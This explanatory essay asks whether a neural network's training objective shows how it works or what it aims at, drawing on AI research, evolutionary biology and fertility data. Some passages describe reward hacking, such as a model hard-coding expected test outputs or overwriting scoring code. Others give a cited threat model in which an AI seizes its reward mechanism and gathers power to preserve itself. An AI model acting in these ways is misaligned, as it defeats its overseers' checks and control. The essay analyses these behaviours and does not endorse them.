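# Does a network's training objective tell us how it works or what it wants?

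## Two common claims about trained networks, and the terms needed to judge them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Its developers choose a measure of how well the network is doing, called the training objective, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers step by step to improve that measure. For the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the first objective is to predict the next piece of a text. Later objectives favour answers that people or programs judge to be good.

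Developers know a network's training objective exactly but understand the finished network much less well, so people often draw conclusions about the network from its objective. One common claim is that a language model is "just predicting the next token", usually with the suggestion that nothing like thought goes on inside it. Another is that an agent trained with rewards "wants reward", usually with the suggestion that a capable enough agent would try to seize the source of its rewards. People mostly use the first claim to reassure others about AI and the second to worry them, but both infer how a network works now, or what it aims at, from how it was trained.

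### Who makes the claims

In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models produce writing by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", not by thinking. Kelsey Piper quoted the line in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) as an example of "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are misleading but seldom literally false. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* called this view of language models "almost a trope".

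Not only critics of AI hold this view. Murray Shanahan, quoted in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024), calls it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does. He does not mean this as a put-down, since in the same passage he finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen.

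*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) states the claim about reward plainly, describing a system that had learned to play arcade games as one that "is motivated by the maximization of some notion of reward". In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI with such a motive might gain control of the mechanism that issues its rewards. It would then have an incentive to preserve itself and gather power "to ensure the ongoing stream of maximal rewards". They present this as a particularly concerning possibility and do not claim that training with rewards must produce it.

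Both claims came up in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel's interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Patel said that language models have a goal, which is next-token prediction. "That's not a goal," Sutton answered. "It doesn't change the world." He said that in reinforcement learning, the right thing to do "is the thing that gets you reward". This is a standard for judging an agent's actions, and the agent itself may or may not care about it.

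### What training does to a network

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, part of a rare word, or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling step then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. The network computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them, according to Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review.

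A loss is a number that measures how badly the network did. For text prediction, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over the training text. If the network gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69; if it gave the token a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Gradient descent reduces the loss. For every weight, it calculates whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss, shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with more text.

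Mitchell notes that a separate training program, the optimizer, makes these changes. The network turns text into probabilities, while the optimizer measures the error and adjusts the weights. Once training stops, the loss plays no further part, and the network goes on producing probabilities with its weights fixed. If anything here pursues a low loss, the natural candidate is the optimizer or the people who run it. We would have to investigate whether the network has come to pursue it too.

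Pretraining is training of this kind on a vast body of text, and it produces a base model. Post-training is everything developers do to the weights afterwards. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes the common recipe as pretraining by next-token prediction, followed by a refinement that maximizes a reward.

The main method for that refinement is reinforcement learning. The network produces some behaviour, a grader gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program that runs the code a model has written, a second model, or a person. The policy is the network seen as a rule that turns situations into actions. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is the next token or the whole reply. In many algorithms the reward multiplies the update, so the higher the reward,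 the more the optimizer raises the probability of what the policy has just done. The policy need not receive the reward as an input.

A later stage of training can also undo part of an earlier one. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to follow instructions and then does worse on a mathematical task it used to handle. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. So even if training once improved an ability, the network may no longer have it.

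### What "it predicts the next token" can mean

The sentence may describe the format of the output. A language model is built to return a probability for each possible next token, so it does this at every stage of training, and would do so even with random weights. A reader commenting on Piper's article in The Argument wrote that all language models "in all stages of production are next token predictors" and that fine-tuning merely shifts the distribution of predictions. This is correct as a statement about format, but it has almost no bearing on what a model can do, since a network that outputs gibberish has the same output format as one that writes working software.

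Even the word "predicts" fits less well after post-training. A base model's probabilities estimate something outside the model, how a piece of human text continues. After reinforcement learning, they are better described as the chances that the model itself will write each token. Sutton made this point to Patel when he said that the next token is "what they should say, what the actions should be", not what the world will do in response.

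The sentence may instead describe how the model was trained, with an optimizer adjusting the weights to lower a prediction loss. That is true of these models, but it is incomplete for chatbots, which are trained further after this pretraining. Piper ran a small base model, GPT-2, on her laptop and asked it who was president in 1880. The model continued her text with invented political biography, because in ordinary text a question is often followed by something other than an answer. When she added a request for iambic pentameter, the model continued that text too. A chatbot tries to write the verse because of its later training. Piper and her commenter disagree about how much of a chatbot's ability comes from each stage, and neither offers a measurement. She credits almost all of the intelligent behaviour to the later training, while he places almost all of the information in the base model.

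Harper's argument depends on a stronger claim than either of these, that the network reaches its probabilities by shallow word association, using something like a big table of which words tend to follow which. Neither the format nor the history implies this. A table of word pairs produces next-token probabilities, but so does a procedure that parses a sum, works it out and puts a high probability on the answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander mocks the table picture by imagining a model that solves an arithmetic problem by recalling that "ree" often appears near "ix". He argues that prediction training can favour real arithmetic, because adding is how a model gets the word after "three plus three is" right. So prediction training doesn't imply shallow processing, but finding out whether a particular model adds requires looking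 inside it.

Grzankowski and colleagues have a different complaint, which is that the phrase explains too little. Take two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens. Why can the first list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s and yet give poor advice on whisking an egg? "It predicts the next token" is equally true of both, so it cannot account for the difference. They also point out that anyone keen on reduction could go further and say that a language model only multiplies arrays of numbers. Hardly anyone is tempted to stop there, and they see no better reason to stop at tokens. (They keep all this apart from the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which concerns whether a model has any grasp of what its words mean.)

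One of Piper's arguments is weaker than the rest. She observes that a chatbot can, on request, write grammatical text full of surprising words, and asks how a machine that could only output the likeliest token would do that. But after a request for surprising words, surprising words are the likely continuation. The example is good evidence against the idea that chatbots always write blandly, though it doesn't refute the description of their output as likely tokens.

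People who know how to build a language model are prone to a related mistake. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* flatly denies that these systems are black boxes, because the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a working one in 200 lines of Python. Such a program specifies the architecture and the training procedure, but what a large model computes depends on billions of weights that are found during training and are not in the code.

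### What "it wants reward" can mean

Here too, a fact about how the network was trained resembles a stronger claim about what it does now. During training, the optimizer used reward from the grader to make some of the policy's actions more probable. The stronger claim is that the trained policy represents reward as something distinct from the task and chooses its actions to get reward.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by Alex Turner (TurnTrout), distinguishes the reward that shapes a system's behavior from the goal the system pursues. Turner finds the two confused in the opening pages of the standard textbook, which describes reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens whatever computation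 led up to it, and while the robot is tidying, that computation is probably about trash and cans. The procedure doesn't guarantee that thoughts about the button are ever strengthened, so the button may play no part in the robot's decisions even though it explains why the robot tidies.

Turner doubted that what he calls a "reward optimizer" would appear, meaning an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Because the definition is about choices, an agent can meet it without holding any explicit symbol for reward, and we can use the term for systems whose insides nobody can read.

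In a later essay, Turner complains that the phrase "reward hacking" confuses the discussion because researchers use it for two things. The first is finding an unintended route to a high score, as when a model writes a test's expected outputs into its program instead of writing a program that works. The second is going after the score itself, as when a model overwrites the scoring code so that it always returns the maximum. The first is common in current systems, and he argues that it does not by itself show that a model values reward. He also objects to the view, which he attributes to Bengio, that reinforcement learning yields reward maximizers by definition.

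The opposite argument, that a deployed model cannot want anything because it is a fixed network, also fails to settle the matter. Cal Newport makes it in *When it Comes to AI*, replying to the biologist Bret Weinstein, who had described a language model as running little experiments to learn what to say "if it wants certain things to happen". Newport is right that the weights stop changing, which rules out the kind of learning Weinstein describes, but it does not rule out having an aim. A chess program's code stays the same throughout a game, and the program still heads for checkmate and finds another way there when its opponent blocks the first. Whether to call that "wanting" is partly a matter of taste, but the behaviour is plainly directed at an outcome.

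### Three questions and a test

Most of these disputes get easier when we separate three questions. The first is how the network came to be as it is, which we answer with a history of its data, objectives and updates. The second is how it works now, meaning the computation, or mechanism, that turns its input into output. The third is what its present behaviour is directed at, or its proximate goal, which is shown by what the network does when circumstances change. Biologists make a similar distinction between ultimate explanations of why a trait exists and proximate explanations of how it operates.

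The LessWrong essay *Two notions of a goal* explains why it is easy to confuse the history that shaped a person's motives with what the person is aiming for. People learn all their lives, so feedback keeps shaping their motives while they act on them. After an agent's training ends, it still acts, but feedback no longer shapes its motives.

Ordinary behaviour rarely reveals an aim, because several aims usually lead to the same act. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may be eating them for her health, and an observer couldn't tell which from any number of ordinary dinners. The observer could learn more if a doctor Alice trusts told her that ice cream would be just as healthy for her. If she then switches, she was probably eating vegetables for her health;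 if she doesn't, she probably likes them, or has at least got used to them.

This is a dissociation test. It separates the result that training rewarded from something that normally accompanied it, and records which of the two the behaviour follows. The test for Turner's robot would be to leave it alone in a room with trash on the floor and the button within reach. His definition of a reward optimizer is a test of this form, and for a public forecast he later defined "reliably" as more than 70 per cent of the time across diverse tasks.

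The result depends on what the subject knows, so Alice has to believe the doctor. A robot that doesn't know the button gives reward will walk past it and pick up the trash. An observer can't conclude from this that the robot doesn't care about reward, because it didn't know where the reward was.

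## Conceptual analysis: what follows from knowing what something was selected for

Biologists faced a version of this problem long before neural networks existed. Natural selection shaped the animals they study, and they have had to work out how much that history tells them about how an animal works now and what it wants.

### One warbler, several causes

Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its migration south on the night of 25 August. He gave four causes, which he considered equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve if it tried to winter in New Hampshire. Unlike the screech owl nesting beside it, it has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to the right signals. The shortening days had made it physiologically ready to leave. Finally, cold air with northerly winds passed over that day and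 triggered its departure.

Mayr, a Harvard zoologist, called the short days and the cold air proximate causes. He called the lack of winter food and the inherited constitution ultimate causes, because they had worked on the species through thousands of generations of selection. He believed that biologists often quarrelled over "the cause" of something when one side meant the proximate cause and the other the ultimate one. In his example, earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land, and the physiologist Jacques Loeb countered with the discovery that eating thyroid gland makes even the youngest tadpole grow legs. But the thyroid explains how legs grow, and life on land explains why tadpoles can grow them, so neither answer refutes the other. People who disagree over whether a chatbot predicts tokens or does arithmetic may be having the same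 kind of quarrel.

In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the study of animal behaviour), distinguished four questions about behaviour. Two are proximate: what controls a behaviour now, and how it develops within one animal's life. The other two are ultimate: what the behaviour contributes to survival, and how it evolved from what the animal's ancestors did.

| Tinbergen's question | The warbler's migration | A trained network |
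|---|---|---|
| What controls it now? | Short days make the bird ready and cold air sets it off | The mechanism, or computation from input to output |
| How did it develop in this individual? | An inherited programme unfolds, with some room for experience | No clear counterpart |
| What is it good for? | The bird avoids starving in winter | It lowers the loss or raises the reward |
| How did it evolve? | Migrating birds descended from ancestors that did not migrate | The sequence of data, objectives and updates |

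### Where the match with a network is loose

The gap in the table matters because selection acts on genes, and the animal then grows from those genes and learns. Mayr stressed that the inherited programme can be more or less open to experience. A young cowbird grows up in another species' nest, yet joins other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, without ever having seen one. A gosling inherits only a readiness to treat the first moving thing it can follow as its parent. A network has no such division, because training adjusts the same weights that later produce the behaviour. Training therefore corresponds to both evolution and growing up, so an analogy with either fits only in part.

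Natural selection and gradient descent also find improvements differently. Mayr pointed out that mutations occur without any relation to what the organism needs, so selection has to wait for useful ones. Gradient descent calculates a helpful change at every step. Developers also choose a training objective in the hope of getting something else, such as a helpful assistant, whereas nobody chose reproductive success as the criterion for warblers. Asking what a network's behaviour is for can therefore mean asking what raised its score or what its developers wanted, and the answers can differ.

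Mayr's distinction is disputed. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) argues that he picked an unusually easy case, since a warbler's migration does not change the seasons it responds to. The peacock's tail is a harder case because it evolved through peahens' preference for it, and that preference evolved along with the tail. How peahens choose mates is a proximate matter, but it is also part of the ultimate explanation of the tail. Laland and colleagues call this reciprocal causation.

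Pretraining on a fixed body of text is like the warbler's case, since the text stays the same whatever the network predicts. Reinforcement learning is closer to the peacock's. The policy produces the behaviour that the grader scores, so how it works at one stage affects what training can reward at the next. To explain why such a policy has a certain habit, we would need to know how earlier versions of it behaved as well as the grader's criteria.

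### From "selected for X" to "aims at X"

Human beings are the obvious counterexample to inferring what something wants from what it was selected for, because selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but some people take vows of celibacy. Mayr's account also explains why the inference is unsafe in general. He held that an individual can act purposefully because it carries a programme, but a historical process cannot. A bird avoiding a predator has a purpose in this sense, and so does a suitably programmed computer. Natural selection has no purpose for the bird to inherit, so we have to study the bird itself to learn what it is after.

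Black-headed gulls show how much a behavior's function can differ from the mechanism that produces it. A gull removes the empty eggshell from its nest shortly after a chick hatches. Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962) studied both the function of this habit and the stimuli that trigger it in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L*. They found that carrion crows and herring gulls spot white eggs more readily than the gulls' own camouflaged ones, and they treated shell removal as part of the nest's camouflage. The cues that trigger removal are cruder than this function suggests. According to an account of the experiments by Reed College students (2006), Tinbergen offered gulls opened shells filled with cotton wool, plaster or lead. The gulls removed all of them except those that weighed as much as a chick. A bird that began to lift a lead-filled shell stopped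 at once.

A crow can see a heavy shell as easily as a light one, so if the gull were working out how to hide its nest, it would have a reason to remove both. Instead it responds to lightness, which in nature distinguishes an empty shell from one with a chick still in it. Selection could favour this cue because gulls did not encounter lead-filled shells.

The philosopher Elliott Sober supplied the standard vocabulary for such cases. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines two terms that sound alike:

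- There is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter, on average, than individuals that lack it.
- There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

Sober illustrated the difference between "selection of" and "selection for" with a children's toy. *From Toys to Games* describes it as a stack of platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom, and balls of several sizes and colours inside. Suppose the smallest balls, and only those, are green. When a child shakes the toy, only green balls reach the bottom. There has been selection of green balls, but selection for small size, since a large green ball would have got stuck.

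Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and every animal that has one trait has the other. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together, nothing can make it true that selection was for one and not the other. Sober (2010) replied in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* that "selection for" is a causal notion. We can find out whether whisky or ice makes a drinker tipsy by serving each alone, and we can likewise ask how an animal would fare if its heart thumped without pumping or pumped silently. Geneticists make this kind of comparison when they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both. But Sober accepts that when two traits are perfectly correlated, one spreads exactly when the other does. Even a harmful gene can spread because it sits close to a useful one on a chromosome.

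When a grader gives a single reward to a whole reply, the training update raises or lowers the probability of every token in it, including tokens that contributed nothing to the reward. Over many replies, the effects on those tokens tend to cancel out, but a stock phrase that usually comes before good answers may become more common along with them.

Training selects for behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. Turner's trash-collecting robot could aim to get trash into the can or to get its trainer to press the reward button. As long as the two events always go together, a robot with either aim would behave the same way and earn the same reward. Unlike the heart's thumping, which is a useless by-product of a useful organ, either aim could cause the rewarded behaviour. Which one the robot ends up with must therefore depend on something besides the reward, such as which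 was easier to learn from its starting weights.

This argument removes a reason for being sure that a network aims at its reward. It does not make that aim unlikely, since aiming at reward is one of the aims that would have produced the behaviour.

### From "trained on X" to "merely does X"

The other inference is from an objective to a mechanism. In the Astral Codex Ten essay on next-token prediction, Scott Alexander argues that this inference confuses levels of optimization. In humans, the outermost level is evolution, which shaped the genome for survival and reproduction. A genome cannot hold the vocabulary of your native language or your mother's face, so evolution gave us ways of learning. Alexander thinks the most powerful of these is predictive coding. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. This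 learning builds a model of the world, including facts such as that tigers pounce. The operations of neurons are a level below that.

He finds the same arrangement in AI, where companies take the place of evolution, next-token prediction takes the place of predictive coding, and the network builds its own model of the world on top of low-level calculations that nobody designed. So a language model is a next-token predictor on the same level that a person is a predictor of sense data, and on the level where a person is doing sums, a language model may be doing sums too. Reproduction explains why we have brains that can solve maths problems, but nobody solves them by thinking about how to reproduce.

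Alexander admits that this last comparison is "slightly off". It matches evolution, the outer level for humans, with next-token prediction, the inner level for AI. In his scheme, evolution corresponds to a company optimizing for profit, and next-token prediction corresponds to the brain predicting its sensory input. He keeps the mismatched version because he thinks it is better for teaching, since his opponents may not know the theory that the brain is a predictor.

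The mismatch barely weakens his reply to "just a next-token predictor". He needs only a case in which an optimization process produced something that works very differently from the criterion it was optimized for, and either pairing gives him one. The corrected pairing is a better match but a less secure premise, because neuroscientists still dispute how much of the brain's work predictive coding explains. The mismatch would matter more to anyone who used evolution to estimate how far a network's aims will drift from its objective. Evolution shapes a person's motives only through a genome and a lifetime of learning, while gradient descent directly adjusts the network that acts.

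Alexander's argument also can't establish that a model thinks. He expects algorithmic differences between people and AIs and allows that some may be important. His argument does rule out settling whether a model thinks by naming its training objective.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make the same point without an analogy. They hold that examining a model's learning objective, architecture or parameters shows neither how it performs difficult tasks nor which capacities we should credit it with. Describing the model as predicting tokens or multiplying matrices only redescribes what we wanted to explain, a mistake they call the Re-description Fallacy. A mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts of a system and how they affect one another. On their account, one part directly affects another if intervening to change the first, with everything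 else held fixed, would change the second. A complete mathematical formula for a language model would be true but useless for explaining why it gave a particular answer.

The same caution applies to inferring how a model works from what it can do. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3, an early model, did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether a reader can track another person's false belief. Tomer Ullman then showed that small changes to the stories made performance much worse, even though the required inference stayed the same. A child and a model can give the same answers by different means, so a high score doesn't reveal the mechanism any more than the objective does.

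### The case for describing a model by what it was built to do

Murray Shanahan treats next-token prediction as an engineering fact about these models and does not commit this fallacy. In another passage that Grzankowski and colleagues quote, he writes that a capable enough model can reduce many tasks that require human intelligence to next-token prediction, which is a claim about how much prediction can accomplish.

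The engineering description he uses is true of every language model, and we can know that without looking inside one. It also guards against reading too much into a model's words. A model that writes "I recommend seeing a doctor" has produced the words of an adviser, but those words alone don't show that it has an adviser's concern for the patient. Someone who keeps to the engineering description until there is evidence for a richer one is being careful. The only problem is the word "just", which adds that no richer description could be true.

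Grzankowski, Downes and Forber attack the "just" with two arguments. The first concerns function, which they take to be what a thing was designed to do. A new use changes a thing's function only if the thing is then developed further for that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when children played with it and the manufacturer then developed it as one, adding colours and moulds. WD-40 was developed to displace water from machine parts. Many people now use it to loosen and lubricate things, but the company has apparently not refined the basic product for that purpose, so it remains, in the paper's words, "just a water displacer". Post-training develops language models further for answering questions and giving advice, so their function has changed, as Play-Doh's did.

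By this standard, a base model is just a next-token predictor, as WD-40 is just a water displacer, because nobody has developed the model further. That holds however well it answers a cleverly worded prompt. A more serious problem is that the argument replaces a short training history with a longer one, which is still an ultimate explanation. It tells us what a chatbot is for but not how it works. The authors grant that WD-40 is good at lubricating. If something that is "just a water displacer" can lubricate well, then something that is "just a next-token predictor" might reason well. They also suggest that it would be hard to see how language models could threaten anyone if they were only token predictors, but a system's dangers depend on what it can do, whatever function we assign to it.

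Their second argument compares the "just" view with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams set out and Richard Dawkins made popular. On that view, selection acts only on genes. The philosopher David Hull replied by separating replicators, which get copied, from interactors, which interact with the environment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, the genes that make a deer swift are replicators and the deer is the interactor. Biologists who studied only the genes would miss how organisms are organized. Likewise, Grzankowski and colleagues say, a model produces text token by token, but it could not produce sensible text unless it had learned how words, sentences and paragraphs fit together.

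The comparison between genes and tokens is weaker than it looks, because genes pass copies of themselves to the next generation and tokens do not. What carries over from one training step to the next is the weights. The paper tries to strengthen the comparison with a simple model of reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries responses at random and gives more weight to those that succeed, much as successful types spread through a population. It then describes next-token training as this kind of reinforcement learning. But in pretraining the text supplies the right answer, and the network does not try out a token and see whether it succeeds. The parallel fits some of the later training better.

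Their observation still holds that a next-token prediction can depend on thousands of earlier tokens and on the relations among them. Someone who says a network is "just" predicting the next token can accept this and reply that it is still prediction. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the interesting question of how the network uses all that context.

### What a training history does let us predict

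Ultimate explanations can account for some of a model's behavior. Token prediction could not explain the baseball model's poor advice on whisking eggs, but the fact that the model was trained on baseball does. That is also a fact about the model's history. The short description was inadequate because it left out the data.

Biologists can make predictions from selection. Sober's favourite example is Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose a population mates at random and sons take as many resources to raise as daughters. If males outnumber females, selection will favour parents who produce daughters. Sober regards this as a mathematical truth when its conditions are stated carefully, and it holds whatever bodily process sets the ratio. So we can sometimes predict which way selection will push a trait without knowing anything about its mechanism.

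Knowing the conditions a trait was selected under also suggests where it will fail. For most of the history of geese, the first moving thing a gosling saw was presumably its mother, so following that thing worked. We can predict that a gosling will follow something else if it sees that first. Tinbergen's lead-filled shells exploited a similar regularity. We can look for such failures by finding a condition that always held during selection and changing it. This also works on language models, whose training on text makes some errors predictable.

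Mayr thought that natural selection explains a great deal and predicts very little. He noted that separate breeding lines under the same selection pressure respond at different rates and with different side effects. He illustrated the limits of biological prediction with an experiment that kept two species of flour beetle together in sifted flour, where one species always displaced the other. At 34°C and 70 per cent humidity, *Tribolium castaneum* won all 30 trials. At 24°C and 30 per cent humidity, *Tribolium confusum* won all 20. At 29°C and 70 per cent humidity, *castaneum* won 55 trials and *confusum* won 11. An observer who knew the conditions could predict the winner in the first two cases but could give only odds in the third. Similarly, if two aims would earn a network the same reward throughout training, developers may be unable to predict which one it will acquire, and could get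 a different one if they repeated the run.

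## Field data: humans were selected for reproduction and do not aim at it

People who take vows of celibacy show that natural selection can produce people who choose not to reproduce, but a sceptic could dismiss them as rare exceptions. The behaviour of ordinary people is better evidence, and researchers have long records of how many children people had and how those children fared. To use these records, we need to state exactly what selection favoured in our ancestors.

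### Inclusive fitness

Counting someone's children comes close, but genes also spread through relatives who carry copies of them. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton therefore proposed a broader measure, inclusive fitness, which is an organism's genetic contribution to later generations through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Each relative counts according to relatedness, *r*, the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of the same gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for a child or full sibling, 1/4 for a grandchild, niece or nephew, and 1/8 for a first cousin. Selection favours helping a relative when

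*rb* > *c*

where *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and *c* is the number the helper gives up. If a woman has one child fewer and this lets her sister raise three more, the condition holds, because half of three is more than one. So a small family is not enough to show that someone has low inclusive fitness.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that selection for inclusive fitness produces adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce, such as the gull's habit of carrying off light eggshells. An organism acts on the trait without checking whether it still helps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, restated the thesis in 2007 using our taste for sugar and fat. Both were scarce when the taste evolved, so it led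 people to calories they needed, but now it leads people to cheeseburgers.

The thesis is compatible with people wanting children. On this view, they want children, sex, status and sweet food each for its own sake, and in ancestral conditions people who pursued these things tended to leave many descendants. If the thesis is right, people will keep pursuing them in new conditions even when they leave fewer descendants as a result.

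### Conditions changed faster than genes could

The conditions humans live in have changed a great deal. According to *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002), our ancestors lived by hunting and gathering for more than two million years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and the urban economy of wages and consumer goods is about 150 years old, or roughly six generations.

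Birth rates have fallen even faster. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* lists 136 countries where women had more than five children on average in 1960. In 44 of them, the average has since dropped below 2.1, the level at which a population roughly replaces itself, and the drop took about 47 years on average. Natural selection could not have changed a whole nation's reproductive habits that quickly, so the same inherited psychology must be able to produce large families in one environment and very small ones in another.

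Contraception is close to a dissociation test on humans. For most of our history sex often led to children, so a desire for sex served reproduction well. Contraceptives separate sex from reproduction, and people choose to take the pill knowing that it prevents pregnancy. Ignorance can't explain their choice, whereas Turner's robot might walk past the button because it doesn't know what the button does.

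However, contraceptives may not be the main cause of the decline. Albania banned them until 1992, yet its fertility fell from about 6.5 children per woman in 1960 to just over 2 in 2002. These figures don't show how much of the fall came before the ban ended, but they suggest that couples can limit their families without modern methods when they want to. They might even want smaller families for evolutionary reasons.

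### Do small families leave more descendants in the end?

*The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* notes that many evolutionary demographers have argued that low fertility is a good way to maximize fitness. Parents have limited time and money, so on this argument two children who get a good education and a secure start might give them more great-grandchildren than six who have to compete for those resources. If so, modern parents are still maximizing fitness, but over more generations than a count of their children covers.

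In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and three co-workers used data on 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether having a small family leads to more grandchildren. They did not find that it does, although children with more siblings got less education and had lower incomes. The study covered only men and stopped at grandchildren, so it would have missed a benefit that appeared in later generations.

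Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed families for longer and used a better sample. They started with babies born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and excluded those they could not trace and those who emigrated permanently before age 60, which left 13,672 people. They used Swedish registers to find nearly all of these people's descendants up to the end of 2009, by which time some had great-great-grandchildren.

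They measured long-term fitness by estimating how many more children each living descendant would have, given the descendant's sex, age and number of children so far. They multiplied each estimate by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member and added up the results. Suppose a woman has one living child who is past childbearing, two grandchildren who can each expect one more child, and a great-grandchild who can expect 1.8. Her score is 0 + 2 × ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 1.8, or about 0.73.

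Small families did bring advantages in education and income. Children with no more than one sibling earned school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than children from families of seven or more, and most of the advantages persisted among the parents' great-grandchildren. But the number of grandchildren, the number of great-grandchildren and estimated fitness all rose almost in a straight line with the number of children a cohort member had, even among the largest families. Members of the cohort had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number the researchers concluded would have maximized their fitness.

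This is strong evidence against the rival reading for one generation in one part of Sweden. Goodman and colleagues caution that other countries may differ. Their score also leaves out help given to relatives, so it measures only part of inclusive fitness. But a niece or nephew is half as closely related to someone as a child is, so making up for one missing child would take two nieces or nephews who would not otherwise have been born. That can't have happened often in a population where siblings were having small families too.

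A more serious difficulty is that couples weren't assigned family sizes at random. If the healthiest or richest couples had the most children, their health or wealth could hide the drawbacks of having more children. *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation* (2014) addresses this problem using genealogies of nearly half a million people in Quebec from the sixteenth to the eighteenth centuries. It measures a couple's fertility by the time between their wedding and first birth, which depends partly on luck. Couples who were more fertile by luck had more children, but couples of intermediate fertility had the most descendants in the long run. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* also reports a trade-off between the number and quality of offspring, using church registers for three generations of preindustrial Finns.

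The rival reading starts from something that was probably true of some past populations. It doesn't follow that the optimum is anywhere near two children, or that the trade-off still works the same way when nearly every child survives. *Life-history tradeoffs in a historical population (1896–1939) undergoing rapid fertility decline* found no trade-off in birth records from a period when family sizes were falling quickly.

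*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) compares twelve evolutionary hypotheses about the decline. Three treat low fertility as adaptive for individuals, families or lineages, and a fourth treats it as adaptive for groups but not for their members. Colleran points out that the adaptive reading requires low-fertility families to turn their advantage into more descendants at some point, and that no evidence so far shows they do. Many evolutionary psychologists accept the mismatch hypothesis, in which modern life misdirects old desires for sex and status, but Colleran finds almost no theoretical work that applies it to fertility decline.

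### What people are after instead

Kaplan and his co-workers have a more detailed explanation of why people have so few children. Human foragers need years of learning before they can feed themselves, so selection favoured parents who invested in their children's skills when those skills were valuable. The food a foraging family gathered also affected how soon the mother could conceive again, through her nutrition and the length of breastfeeding, so families with more food tended to have more children. Money and land don't have this effect on the body. In a modern economy education pays very well, so parents put their resources into schooling for themselves and their children, start families later and aim for about two children. Some then find they have waited too long to have even two.

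The Swedish results fit this account, since small families gained education and income but had fewer descendants. But the results don't show what the parents intended. A couple might have stopped at two children because of poor health or a small flat. Kaplan and his co-workers also warn that their American data can't be a definitive test, because they ran some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses.

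Itao (2026), in *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, applies a similar idea to whole countries, using data on 237 countries and territories from 1800 to 2020. Before about 1950, birth rates mostly fell as life expectancy rose, so that the product of the two stayed roughly constant. Since then they have fallen faster, halving with about every twelve years added to life expectancy. Itao reproduces both patterns with a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how long to educate them, to maximize the children's total economic output. As lives get longer, education has more years to raise that output, so parents educate their children for longer and have fewer of them. If the parents in the model wanted as many offspring as possible, they would not educate them at all.

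The fit shows that an aim other than reproduction can account for the broad pattern. It can't show that parents have that aim, because Itao built the aim into the model, and national averages are weak evidence of any couple's reasons.

### What the human case proves

The fertility studies measure results rather than aims. If low fertility had turned out to maximize fitness, people still might not have been aiming at fitness, just as a gull can hide its nest well by responding to the weight of a shell. Failure to maximize fitness is better evidence about aims than success would be when people know how to have more children, could afford to, and decide not to, as many people in rich countries do.

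Humans are a clear exception to any rule that the products of a selection process always pursue what they were selected for, and one clear exception is enough to refute such a rule. But the human case doesn't show how common exceptions are. Billions of people share nearly all of their evolutionary history, so they are closer to one training run than to billions. The case also doesn't show that the same thing must happen in a neural network, which is trained very differently.

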